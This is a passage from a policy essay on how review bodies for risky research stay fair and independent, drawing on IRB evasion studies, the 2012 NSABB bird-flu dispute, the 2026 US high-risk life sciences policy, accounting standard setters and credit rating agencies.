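Complaints about slow or rude boards matter more because researchers don't always comply. In *The IRB Paradox* (2005), Keith-Spiegel and Koocher described some who didn't. One investigator collected research data as ordinary classwork and homework, then asked the IRB for permission to use data that already existed. Another wrote long proposals to bore the reviewers and left out or distorted whatever they might object to. Others started collecting data before approval or never applied at all. In the most serious case, an investigator whose proposal had failed after two appeals submitted a paper with contrived data and claimed to have followed the board's requirements.

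Several of these tactics would work almost unchanged for AI research. A model's developers could call an experiment quality assurance, much as others call one classwork, and they could easily bury a worrying test result in a long technical document.

The stories show that evasion happens but not how often. Koocher recalled sending out more than 1,000 anonymous questionnaires and getting perhaps 400 to 600 back, and some people phoned to tell their stories. People with a grievance are the most likely to do that. Keith-Spiegel heard mostly from social and behavioral scientists, partly because Keith-Spiegel is one, and suspected that the more extreme evasions were rarer in biomedicine, where the risks to subjects may be greater. If that is right, researchers are most tempted to evade review when they think the danger is trivial.

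Keith-Spiegel and Koocher also ran an experiment in which scientists read about a fictional investigator who committed some form of misconduct after an IRB turned down the investigator's proposal. The IRB treated the investigator fairly in some versions and unfairly in others. According to the grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the plan was to test whether unjust treatment would make readers judge the misconduct less serious and feel more sympathy for the offender. Keith-Spiegel reported that readers did feel much more sympathy, although they still disapproved of what the investigator had done. The unfairness probably caused the sympathy, because the experimenters controlled how the board behaved. The experiment doesn't show that unfair treatment leads scientists to cheat, and its result matters mainly because colleagues who sympathize may be less inclined to report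 someone.

Brian Martinson and colleagues have the largest body of evidence on what scientists say they do themselves. In 2002 they approached 4,160 early-career and 3,600 mid-career scientists with NIH funding for a survey, described in *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research*, a paper on how ethics training and mentoring relate to misbehavior. *Normative dissonance in science*, which appears to draw on the same survey, has 3,247 responses, so fewer than half of those approached took part. In a 2006 analysis, Martinson's group found that scientists who felt unfairly treated were more likely to admit misbehavior, especially if their careers were still insecure.

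The group mailed a second survey to 5,000 faculty members at 50 leading US research universities in 2006 and 2007, and the results were similar. According to *The importance of organizational justice in ensuring research integrity* (2010), scientists who saw their workplaces as fairer also reported better conduct.

In ordinary workplaces, perceived fairness is only modestly linked to behavior. *Dark Tetrad and workplace deviance* cites a meta-analysis that found an average correlation with harmful behavior at work of −0.22 for procedural justice and −0.28 for distributive justice. Squaring these correlations shows that about 5% of the variation in behavior goes along with the first kind of fairness and 8% with the second. Effects of this size could still matter to a review body, because a single concealed result might be the dangerous one, but other factors must explain most of the difference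 between candid and evasive researchers.

The modest association between perceived injustice and misbehavior may not be causal. Scientists who have cut corners have a motive to decide afterwards that the system was unfair. Pressure to publish could make people both resentful and careless. In these surveys the same person reports both the injustice and the misbehavior, so a bitter mood could affect both answers. The worst offenders may also lie or not return the questionnaire.

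The definition of misbehavior is also a problem. A third of the respondents to the 2002 survey admitted to at least one of ten serious kinds of misbehavior in the previous three years. A letter in ASM News, *Scientists Behaving Badly*, noted that the most common kind, at 15.5%, was changing "the design, methodology or results" of a study under pressure from a funder. The survey thus counted changing a design at a funder's request, which can be proper, together with changing results, which is fraud.

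The biggest gap for a review body is that most of this work concerns how fair scientists find their working lives in general, including their departments and universities. A later survey of research climate, described in Martinson (2013), *Getting from Regulatory Compliance to Genuine Integrity*, does include three questions on IRBs and animal care committees, including one on how respectful they are to researchers. The survey's measures correlated as expected with what faculty and postdoctoral researchers at 40 universities said about their own conduct, but Martinson cautions that the measures don't show how any individual behaves.

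Unfair review probably makes some researchers less candid. The stories, the experiment and the surveys all suggest this, but no one knows how large the effect is.

### Would AI researchers want the same things?

The earlier uses of the IRB-RAT that Liu and colleagues list, in the United States, India, Peru and Singapore, all concern boards that review research on human subjects. AI researchers have been surveyed on narrower questions. Kaffee and colleagues asked them about dual use, and Stanford surveyed the researchers who went through its own review. Neither survey shows how AI researchers would rank speed, fairness and expertise in a body that could hold back their results, so any answer has to be extrapolated from people in other fields.

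AI researchers almost certainly share biomedical researchers' wish for speed, and probably feel it more strongly. A two-month wait for an IRB delays a biomedical researcher's work, but an AI researcher who waits that long may find that another group has published the same result. The wish for unbiased reviewers should carry over too, since it was near the top in three quite different countries.

Agreement about the purpose of review may not carry over from IRBs to AI research. In Singapore, Labude and colleagues found that 86% of respondents thought IRB review had a positive effect on the protection of participants. Respondents complained about how their boards worked but accepted their purpose. Some AI researchers, like the critics of OpenAI's decision on GPT-2, doubt that withholding a result does any good. Fair procedures help people accept a decision they dislike, but they may do much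 less for someone who thinks no decision was needed. If so, an AI review body would have to persuade researchers that the hazard is real before fair procedures could do much to win their acceptance.

Some of what researchers want would also be harder for an AI review body to provide than for an IRB. A full explanation of a refusal was among the more important items in Singapore, and an IRB needs little more than the time to write one. If an AI review body refuses publication because a method would help attackers, the explanation may itself be an information hazard. The body could explain its decision fully to the researchers concerned, who already know the method, but their colleagues, who will have to decide whether to submit the next project, would see only the refusal.

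The IRB surveys also mostly reached people in universities and hospitals, who typically write their own proposals and deal with the board themselves. In a company, managers and lawyers may decide whether a project goes to outside review, and they are likely to ask first whether competitors face the same demands. A review body that covered only some companies would have no good answer to this objection, which is Koocher's complaint about the consent form on a larger scale.

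Researchers' opinion of the review body would still matter inside a company, because managers and lawyers know only what the research team tells them. The workplace studies in the meta-analysis suggest that people outside universities also behave somewhat worse when they feel unfairly treated. An engineer who thinks the reviewers are arrogant or lack expertise can omit an ambiguous test result from the summary, and neither the company's lawyers nor the review body would probably find out.

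## Can a government review body be independent of those who fund the research?

In April 2012, a leaked letter gave researchers a rare look at how independent the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) was. The board advised the US government on dual-use biology research. In the letter, a board member accused officials of planning a meeting so that the board would reverse its own advice.

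Those officials worked for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal agency that funds biomedical research. NIH also supplied the board's staff. The dispute is therefore a good test of whether a funder can run a review body without steering it.

### The board's two rulings on bird flu

In the fall of 2011, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review two unpublished papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin the other to *Nature*. Both had produced mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread between people. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), nobody had been sure until then that H5N1 could adapt to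 spread among mammals. That was important news for health officials, but the specific findings would also help someone make such a virus.

The board recommended publishing both papers without the details that would allow misuse. Maher reported in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that under this plan only vetted experts would have seen the full data and methods.

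In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting on the two studies, where the authors presented unpublished data and clarified some points. Participants favored full publication, and the authors then revised their papers. Meanwhile, US officials had come to see selective sharing as too difficult. According to Maher, they essentially removed that option, so the board would have to vote for full publication or none.

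The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, convened the board in a closed session on March 29 and 30. Members read the revised papers, discussed them with the authors, heard from flu experts, journal editors and health officials, and received a classified security briefing. They unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They also recommended, by 12 votes to 6, publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

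The majority thought the mutations in Fouchier's paper did not appear to produce a virus that both caused severe disease and spread through the air between ferrets, so the paper would not enable misuse in the near term. The minority thought the modified virus did spread that way and seemed as harmful as the strain it came from.

They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the data to help officials watch for dangerous strains, and worried that withholding it would damage cooperation with other countries. The minority replied that existing surveillance could not detect such a virus before it spread, and that attention to laboratory mutations might distract from those that mattered in nature.

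### Osterholm's charges and NIH's reply

Michael Osterholm, who directs an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, was one of the six. On April 12 he sent a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy, and shared it with the rest of the board. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) is the most detailed report on the letter. Osterholm's center publishes CIDRAP News, but Maher gives much the same account of the main charges in *Nature*. Patterson replied on April 25, and CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) covers her answers.

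Osterholm mainly charged that NIH staff had picked an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He said he was not suggesting a sinister motive, but he saw a bias toward getting the government out of a dilemma rather than carefully weighing the risks and benefits. Patterson denied that the agenda favored any outcome. She wrote that her staff had sent members a draft on March 21 and had found no comments from Osterholm.

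This is a charge about independence. Patterson's reply shows that Osterholm could have objected in advance, but it also confirms that NIH wrote the agenda and gave members about a week to respond.

The loss of the redaction option seems to me better evidence of outside control than the choice of speakers.

The board's formal task was to advise whether to communicate the results and, "if so, to what extent", which should have left room for partial publication. Officials had concluded that a secure system for sharing the details would take too long to build, if it could be built at all. They may have been right, but the board had not given up on its original solution, since it still called for such a system in March.

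Osterholm also said that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the experiments had a conflict of interest, because they did the same kind of research as Fouchier and Kawaoka and the board's advice would affect their own work. This charge concerns the independence of the witnesses rather than that of the board's members. Patterson answered that the board consisted of experts chosen for their ability to give impartial advice. That is a good answer only if enough members knew the relevant laboratory techniques to judge what the witnesses told them.

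Osterholm also said he had recommended disinterested experts whom NIH did not invite, but Patterson said NIH had received no suggestions from him.

His other complaints were mostly about evidence:

- He called the security briefing one of the most "useless" he had heard, because it ignored careless scientists who might repeat the work in unsafe laboratories. Patterson said she could not discuss its contents, but that many members had found it "thorough and helpful".
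- He said nobody from frontline surveillance had spoken. Patterson pointed to an official from the US Department of Agriculture and a senior one from the World Health Organization.
- He wanted data on whether the mutations would help anyone develop vaccines or antiviral drugs, which leading experts doubted.

A fully independent board could have heard the same weak briefing, but it could also have postponed the vote and called more witnesses. When a funder plans the meeting, members who notice a gap in the evidence have to ask the funder to fill it, which makes weak evidence partly a problem of independence.

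In his letter, Osterholm also revealed that Fouchier had told the board about a further mutation that was not in the paper. He expected the same argument over the next manuscript and said the board had "kicked the can down the road". Patterson thought Osterholm was confusing the board's narrow task with a larger debate. The task was narrow, but the government had set it.

None of this shows that NIH rigged the vote. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge on the board, said the letter made "very valid points", but she and Osterholm had both been on the losing side. Still, Osterholm had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper and said he supported this kind of work.

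The dispute shows that even if every NIH official acted in good faith, the agency had no easy way to prove it to a board member who doubted it. NIH funded biomedical research, and Osterholm thought it might have paid for Fouchier's newest experiment. NIH had also planned the meeting at which the board dropped its objections.

Flu researchers had less reason to complain, because the board had recommended publication. As a concession, they also voluntarily halted their H5N1 work until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

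### From funders' review to a "third-party" body

On the day the March meeting began, the government announced a new policy on research with 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. It directed federal agencies to review the studies they funded for potential risks (Akst, *Risky Research Review*). NSABB welcomed the policy because the board wanted reviewers to find problems before a manuscript was ready to publish. But the policy made funders responsible for judging research they were paying for.

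Later versions kept much of this arrangement. The magazine Reason (2025) complained that under the 2024 policy, agencies such as NIH still decided which experiments qualified for tougher scrutiny. A separate health department panel had existed since 2017, but it could review only the handful of experiments sent to it.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) replaced those rules and bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it a new trait or strengthen an existing one. The policy counts this research as dangerous if it could seriously harm society and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment.

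Agencies can still fund research that only has the potential to do this, but an "independent third-party review body" must examine it first. ASPR, the health department's office for emergency preparedness, says that the body will evaluate research "rigorously and impartially" and that the policy will restore public trust (*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, web page). NIH's director, Bhattacharya, promised "independent, top-down assessments" in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

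A proposal goes through these steps:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the project is dangerous or potentially dangerous and attests to the answer in writing. A negative attestation states that it is neither.
2. If the project might qualify, the researcher and a committee at the institution write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The committee has at least five members with life science expertise and no conflicts of interest. Another official certifies that the application is truthful.
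3. If the funding agency is considering the proposal, it checks the attestation. For a potentially dangerous project, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, and sends both to the review body.
4. The review body makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable.
5. The agency decides whether to fund the work. If it does, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

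If ongoing work might have become dangerous as the policy defines it, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. The review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive information.

This procedure partly fixes the problem of funders deciding what gets reviewed. Agencies have to look for risky proposals that researchers have missed, and the review body may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, but the policy sets no minimum. Researchers who attest that a project is harmless also avoid the extra assessment and a wait of perhaps three months, so the audits would have to be frequent enough to offset that incentive.

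A researcher or institution that deliberately makes a false attestation can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life science money for up to five years. The same penalties apply to a failure to "recognize and report" dangerous research that nobody anticipated. Punishing lies should encourage candor, but the threat of punishment for an honest mistake could lead careful researchers to report everything or avoid the subject, and could give someone who discovers a mistake late a reason to keep quiet.

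For AI in biology, the U.S. Government policy creates only an interagency group to monitor developments, not the new oversight body that Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) described. Purely computational work, including software that designs new organisms, is exempt from the ban unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. Review begins when someone proposes to make the organism.

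### Who will sit on the new body?

The U.S. Government policy calls for a review body of officials and experts in many fields, including microbiology, biosafety, cybersecurity, ethics, law enforcement and national security. The body must provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The policy does not specify how many members the body will have, how long they will serve, who will choose them or how many can be government officials. It does not exclude officials from the agencies that fund the research.

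Other federal boards have more definite rules. The National Biodefense Science Board, which advises the health secretary, has 13 voting members from outside the federal government, according to ASPR's *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board (NBSB)* (2026). Four come from industry, four come from academia, and the other five include a public health official and a representative of health care consumers. Federal officials can join only as non-voting members. The health secretary still appoints everyone, but must follow these rules.

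Two of the 2026 rules bear on Osterholm's complaints. One requires that law enforcement, intelligence and defense agencies get an opportunity to share information with the body, which could produce better security advice than he thought NSABB received. The other, on conflicts of interest, helps less because it covers members but not the outside experts they consult, whom Osterholm had objected to.

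The agencies were supposed to establish the body within 90 days, by October 18. They do not appear to have published its charter or a list of members by early December 2026, although it could have started work without an announcement.

The delay matters to researchers whose work is on hold. In July 2025, ASM (2025), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, protested on behalf of 40 organizations that the government had suspended dozens of grants under a May executive order. A year later, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects paused until NIH had set its own requirements. The 90-day target does not count most of the time these researchers spend waiting.

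### Objections to the ban and objections to the body

Most critics of the 2026 policy have objected to its prohibitions or their vagueness. ASM (2026) supported "a robust oversight process" but said the definitions were broad, the penalties high and the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous. It did not mention the review body. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research.

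The complaint about ambiguity is justified. The policy defines dangerous research as having a "substantial risk" of a harmful outcome and potentially dangerous research as having a "non-trivial likelihood" of one, with no number or worked example to separate them. It also defines a risk-reduction plan as "not a plan" for allowing potentially dangerous research, even though such research can be funded only after reviewers have seen such a plan.

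Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, was also concerned about the policy's wording. He said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

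Lipsitch's earlier comments suggest that he would judge the body partly by its openness. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that he gave the 2024 policy an A minus because it was clearer than the old guidance, but was disappointed that the government would not give the public details about risky projects. At a workshop held by Gillum and Vogel, 45 biosafety officers, compliance professionals and researchers described ambiguous language in the 2024 policy and a lack of practical federal guidance. The complaint about wording therefore predates the new body and would probably remain even if its members were fully independent.

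Few people have objected to the body itself. Brenna Doran, an infection prevention consultant, came closest in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), asking what gap another committee would fill and "who chooses who sits at the table". In *What the heck is 'gain-of-function'?* (Czopek, 2026), the microbiologist Felicia Goodrum said that institutions and funding agencies already review experiments carefully, though improvements are possible. Goodrum's defense of the existing system also implies that a funder can be an adequate reviewer.

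The lack of objections may mean that researchers accept the idea of a central reviewer. They may also not have objected because the reviewer had no members or rulings to object to, and a ban on their work was a more urgent problem.

Some researchers worry more about politicians controlling the funders than about funders being too friendly to science. In November 2026, AIBS (2026), an association for the biological sciences, joined 70 other organizations in asking Congress to block a proposed rule from the White House Office of Management and Budget, saying they wanted to protect NIH grants from political interference. Their letter concerned grants in general, but the same office receives researchers' attestations and annual reports under the July policy. A review body independent of NIH but not of the White House would not reassure these groups.

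### Four kinds of independence

"Independent" can refer to at least four things: who appoints the body's members, who pays for it, who controls its agenda, and whether anyone can overrule its decisions. A body can be independent in one of these ways but not the others.

| Kind of independence | NSABB in 2012 | The 2026 review body |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointment | Not at issue in the dispute | Not guaranteed: funding agencies set the body up, with no rule on who picks members |
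| Budget | Doubtful: NIH supplied the staff | Not guaranteed: the policy has no provision for a separate budget |
| Agenda | Weak: the health department set the task and NIH planned the meeting | Partial: the body writes its own criteria and can audit, but agencies send it the cases |
| Final decision | None: it gave advice | None on paper: the funding agency decides |

The 2026 body's best claim to independence is in setting its agenda. It will write its own charter, procedures and criteria, and can ask for more information about a project. Its audits could also uncover cases that an agency missed.

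The fast track has a weakness, however. Agency heads, after consulting White House officials, can request a review within 30 days for research that responds to an emergency or is critical to national security. They can do so only if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks, so an agency head must judge this before asking the body to assess it. Reviewers might find it hard to disagree with that judgment, especially in a hurry.

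The new body may have more influence over the final decision than its formal powers suggest. If it found that a project met the definition of dangerous research, an agency that funded the project anyway could be accused of breaking the ban. The annual report could also embarrass an agency that ignored a recommendation, if the report is detailed enough for readers to compare the advice with what the agency did.

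Two bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would create an independent board to review and approve federal funding for high-risk life science research, according to GAO, the congressional watchdog. Such a board could stop NIH from funding a project that NIH wanted to fund. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*, which supports the legislation, notes that a Senate committee passed its version 11 to 2.

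Giving a review board a veto would address the worry about funders approving their own projects, but it might not increase the trust of researchers, who also want a board to stand up to outside critics. The board could use its veto to protect sound research from political pressure, or it could give in to that pressure, and researchers would then have no sympathetic funder to overrule it. Much would depend on who appointed the members and whether anyone could remove them for an unpopular ruling.

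Researchers would also have little say in the 2026 body. The policy gives them no right to nominate members, speak to the reviewers or appeal. NSABB at least discussed the H5N1 papers with their authors, and IRB researchers rate that kind of hearing highly. The new body could use its own procedures to offer hearings and to let members choose witnesses and call for more evidence before voting. Only the agencies or Congress can give it a protected budget or the power to make the final decision.

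## How do private standard setters stay independent of the industries that pay for them?

A review body outside government also needs funding, and the most likely source is the industry whose work it would judge. Accounting has had this problem for decades. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes the rules that American companies follow when they report their profits and debts. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) does the same for much of the rest of the world. More than 140 jurisdictions use the IASB's standards, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of its parent organization, the IFRS Foundation.

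Both boards set standards but do not judge individual companies' accounts. Auditors check accounts against the rules, and regulators punish companies that break them. Still, a single rule can have large financial effects. A company that has to count its executives' stock options as a cost reports a lower profit, though its business has not changed, and the lower figure can shrink bonuses or breach the terms of a loan. Banks have even more at stake, because regulators use their accounts to judge whether they hold enough capital. Audit firms also have a stake, because they have to apply the rules, keep their clients, and sometimes defend their judgments in court.

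### Keeping the payers away from the rules

Each board relies on a separate foundation to raise its money and pick its members. The Financial Accounting Foundation, a private nonprofit founded in 1972, does this for FASB, according to Lumen Learning's *The Role of the FASB*. The IFRS Foundation's trustees do the same for the IASB. Several of those trustees come from companies, including the finance chief of Tata Steel, but they have no vote on the standards' content. A Monitoring Board of public authorities approves every trustee's appointment. Its members include the European Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets.

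The people who vote on standards nearly all work full time, and they have to cut ties with former employers. An auditor who joins FASB gives up a partnership and cannot count on getting it back. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but it doesn't change the outlook a person acquires over twenty years in an audit firm, and a member may still want a job in the industry afterwards.

A new standard normally starts as a public draft that anyone can comment on. The IASB makes its technical decisions in public meetings and publishes the meeting papers in advance. Both boards publish their reasons with the final standard, along with those of any members who voted against it.

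Government agencies work in much the same way. Mattli and Büthe's article *Global Private Governance* uses a version of principal-agent theory, which Guston also drew on, to explain why private bodies adopt such procedures. They think a key reason is the political climate in which a private body receives its authority. FASB's authority over listed companies comes from the SEC, which has the legal power to write accounting rules itself and could take the job back.

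Until 2002 FASB relied partly on donations, and a company or audit firm could stop giving after a rule it disliked. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed that year after the Enron fraud, provided for an annual fee on listed companies instead. The SEC (2003) then confirmed that FASB met the act's criteria. Each company's share of the fee depends on its market value, and it must pay even if it dislikes the rules. In 2024, 8,706 companies paid $42.9 million, according to CFO Dive (2026). The fee raised $32.8 million in 2025. The 2026 fee is about 11% lower and covers a little over half of FASB's $55.3 million budget.

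The act allows other income, such as publication sales, only if the SEC judges that this income does not endanger the board's independence. The foundation has told the SEC that it takes no contributions from the accounting profession, according to the SEC's *Order Regarding Review of Financial Accounting Standards Board (“FASB”) Accounting Support Fee* (2025).

The fee protects FASB from companies, but the SEC has to review it every year, which gives the SEC leverage over the board. *FASB's Fee Hike Falls Short* (2008) reports that in 2007 the office of the SEC's chief accountant refused to sign off on FASB's budget until the foundation gave the SEC more say in appointing board members and trustees. An SEC spokesman denied that the agreement expanded the agency's power.

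In January 2026 the SEC approved much larger cuts at another body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and is also funded by a fee. Deloitte's *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget* (2026) lists an 18.4% cut in that fee, a 42% cut in board members' pay and a 52% cut in the chairman's. Some observers told CFO Dive that they saw the budget as an attempt to constrain the board's enforcement work. FASB's cut was small, and the accounting professor Jack Castonguay did not expect it to affect the standards.

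The IASB cannot make anyone fund it. Of its £28.3 million income in 2025, 48% came from jurisdictions, 43% from earnings such as licence fees, and 9% from companies and other donors. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the largest audit firms, each gave $865,652 to the IASB's parent body, the IFRS Foundation, and also paid licence fees. Some of the money from jurisdictions also comes from companies. Germany's share, for example, includes a voluntary levy that Deutsche Bank, Siemens and dozens of others pay.

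The foundation knows this is a weakness. Its managing director, Michel Madelain, said it needed to replace voluntary donations with stable, long-term arrangements, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Accounting Rulemaker Set to Lose $6.5 Million, Needs New Funding* (2025). Cost cutting has since returned the foundation to surplus, though the IASB still ran a £1.4 million deficit in 2025. The trustees are shrinking the IASB from 14 members to 10 by the end of 2028. The new leaders come from bank supervision, not companies or audit firms. Cohn's *New chairs named for IASB, IFRS Foundation* (2026) reported that Steven Maijoor of the Dutch central bank would chair the trustees and that Sam Woods, who ran Britain's bank regulator, would chair the IASB.

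Unstable funding also gives governments a chance to put pressure on a standard setter. In 2007 the SEC decided to let foreign companies use IASB standards in the United States without reconciling their figures to American rules. In September 2025 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, warned that the agency might review that decision if the IASB lacked "full, stable funding," according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC May Reconsider Foreign Companies' Use of Global Accounting Standards in US* (2025).

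Atkins also asked the foundation to put spending on the IASB ahead of "specious and speculative issues", as Romanek reports in *SEC Chair Atkins Urges IFRS Foundation to Forego ISSB Support*. He meant the work of a newer sister board on sustainability reporting. Despite this, the foundation has since approved a plan that funds the sister board through 2031, according to ESG Today's *IFRS Foundation Approves 5-Year Operating and Financing Plan for ISSB*.

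### October 2008

The IASB did give way in October 2008, when European governments got it to change a standard in about a week.

The standard, IAS 39, sorted a bank's financial assets into categories. Banks had to report assets in the trading category at market value, so a fall in price reduced their profit. They could report ordinary loans at cost and record a loss only when there was evidence that the borrower would not repay in full. As markets seized up in 2008, banks with bonds in the trading category faced heavy losses. American rules let a bank move assets out of that category in rare circumstances, but the IASB's rules did not, and European leaders complained that this put their banks at a disadvantage.

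EU finance ministers asked for action on October 7, according to a European Commission statement carried by Mondo Visione (2008). The IASB's trustees let it suspend its normal procedure, and it issued the change on October 13 without publishing a draft, according to the audit firm KPMG's *Reclassification of financial assets* in The Philippine Star (2008). EFRAG, the EU's accounting adviser, acknowledges in *IAS 39 and IFRS 7 Amendments* that it endorsed the change the next day, also without public consultation. A committee of the member states unanimously approved it on October 15, according to IAS Plus' *EC Declaration on IAS 39 and IFRS 7* (2008).

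The new rule let banks move many assets out of the trading category, and the board backdated it to July 1. Suppose a bond was worth 100 on July 1 and 80 at the end of September. The bank could treat the bond as if it had left the trading category on July 1, and the fall of 20 would not reduce its third-quarter profit.

The board knew that the change did not really match American practice. The American rules on moving assets came with rules on how far to write down an asset that had gone bad. According to the notes in IAS Plus' *Reclassification of Financial Instruments Under IAS 39*, someone pointed out at the meeting where the board agreed to bypass its procedure that copying the permission without the write-down rules would not put banks on equal terms. Two board members, James Leisenring and John Smith, dissented for this reason.

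Mazars' *Widespread use of the amendment to IAS 39* found that 11 of 12 European banks had used the amendment to move assets, avoiding €13.5 billion in losses. In a larger group of 219 European banks, only about a third used it extensively.

The trade magazine The Accountant reported widespread support among accountants for the change. But it also reported that an IASB member told a meeting in London that the board had heard "loud and clear" that future changes must go through the full procedure. Investors, analysts, auditors and the companies that prepare accounts had all demanded this. People who liked the result still objected to how the board had reached it, which is a complaint about procedural justice, and some of the objectors belonged to the industry that had gained.

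The concession also led to more demands. Forvis Mazars' *IFRS newsletter* (2008) reported that the Commission promptly sent the IASB a list of other problems to resolve by the end of the year. In 2009, under more pressure from European politicians, the board brought forward part of its review of IAS 39. This time it planned to publish a draft first, according to The Accountant's *IFRS users could have a new financial instruments classification*.

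In 2010 the foundation adopted a constitution that closed the gap its trustees had used. The board can now shorten a comment period in exceptional circumstances if three-quarters of the trustees agree, but it cannot skip comments altogether. The Monitoring Board dates from 2009, although regulators had proposed it before October 2008. A committee of trustees also meets in public to check whether the boards have followed their procedures. In 2025 the committee approved a shorter comment period for one set of changes to the sustainability standards.

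These rules would have slowed the board down in 2008 and given investors a chance to object, but the EU would still have had leverage. The EU decides which IASB standards become law for its companies, and in 2004 it adopted IAS 39 only after cutting parts of it. If the board had refused, the EU could have made its own exception.

FASB's guaranteed income did not protect it from similar pressure. In March 2009, members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chairman to loosen the American rules on market-value accounting. FASB voted for changes three weeks later, after a comment period of about two weeks.

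### Lobbying on draft standards

Most pressure on standard-setting boards comes through their consultations. In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli studied the International Accounting Standards Board and the two organizations that produce 85% of international product standards. They surveyed businesses in several countries and industries and found that rule making by technical experts is highly political.

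Büthe and Mattli (2011) argue in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* that a country's businesses win influence over international rules when its institutions inform them of new proposals and combine their interests into a single position. American institutions do this in finance and European ones do it for product standards, so American interests tend to prevail in international financial rules and European interests in product rules. The Europeans won in finance in October 2008, but this may still support the argument, since they did so by going through their governments and skipping the consultation.

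The surveys suggest that an open comment period favors whoever is organized enough to use it. A large bank can pay people to follow every draft, while most savers will never hear of one. If an AI review body asked for public comment on its criteria, the largest labs would have the same advantage over a four-person university group. The surveys mainly compare countries, however, so they do not show that industry usually gets its way over investors.

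Companies may also get a draft changed because their objections are right. In March 2026 FASB paused a project on debt exchanges to consider more feedback, including from its council on private companies, according to Forvis Mazars' *Quarterly Financial Reporting Update* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a board changed its position because it was persuaded or because it yielded to pressure. Published reasons and dissents help because readers can at least check whether the argument supports the change.

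### Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, separated their funding from their judgments far less than the accounting boards did. Before 2008, as now, the company that issued a bond usually chose the agency and paid for the rating. If the company disliked a preliminary rating, it could try another agency, a practice called rating shopping. Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's, testified that "a large part of the blame" lay with these two features of the business, according to WatersTechnology's *'Issuer-Pays' Rating Model Draws Fire*.

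The cleanest evidence that payment affects ratings comes from 1974, when S&P stopped charging investors for corporate bond ratings and began charging issuers, as Moody's already did. A 2012 study by Jiang, Stanford and Xie found that S&P had rated the same bonds lower than Moody's before the switch, and that its ratings rose afterwards until the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated in bonds where S&P had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer. Lee et al. (2021) cite this study, among several others, in favor of having investors pay.

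More recent work compares S&P with Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* looked at companies that S&P rated more highly than Egan-Jones did. These companies were riskier than others with the same S&P rating. Further tests indicated that ratings inflation explained part of the difference between the two agencies' ratings, though the rest could be honest disagreement.

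InvestmentNews' *Credit raters favor companies that pay them the most* (2011) describes a study of defaults over 30 years. No A-rated national government defaulted, but 1.8% of A-rated corporate bonds and 27.2% of A-rated structured products, such as bundles of mortgages, did. Issuers of structured products also paid the rating agencies the highest fees. The fees may not explain the whole gap, because the housing crash hit mortgage products hardest and the agencies had less experience with them.

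Selling other services to the issuers they rate may have a similar effect on rating agencies. In *Non-Rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest*, Baghai and Becker (2018) studied India, where agencies had to disclose which issuers also bought services such as consulting. Those issuers got higher ratings and defaulted more often than others with the same rating.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends issuer payment by pointing out that even among mortgage products, those with higher ratings defaulted less often. This shows that the rating agencies put the products in roughly the right order, but it doesn't rule out inflated ratings, because raising every rating by two grades would leave the order unchanged.

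A better defense of having issuers pay is that other payers have their own biases. Many funds are allowed to hold only highly rated bonds, so investors can also want generous ratings, which let a fund buy riskier bonds that pay more. Lee et al. found no consistent evidence in their own tests that agencies favored the issuers who paid them, and raised concerns about bias in ratings that investors pay for. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that rating shopping inflates ratings but argues that ending issuer payment would not be enough to make them accurate.

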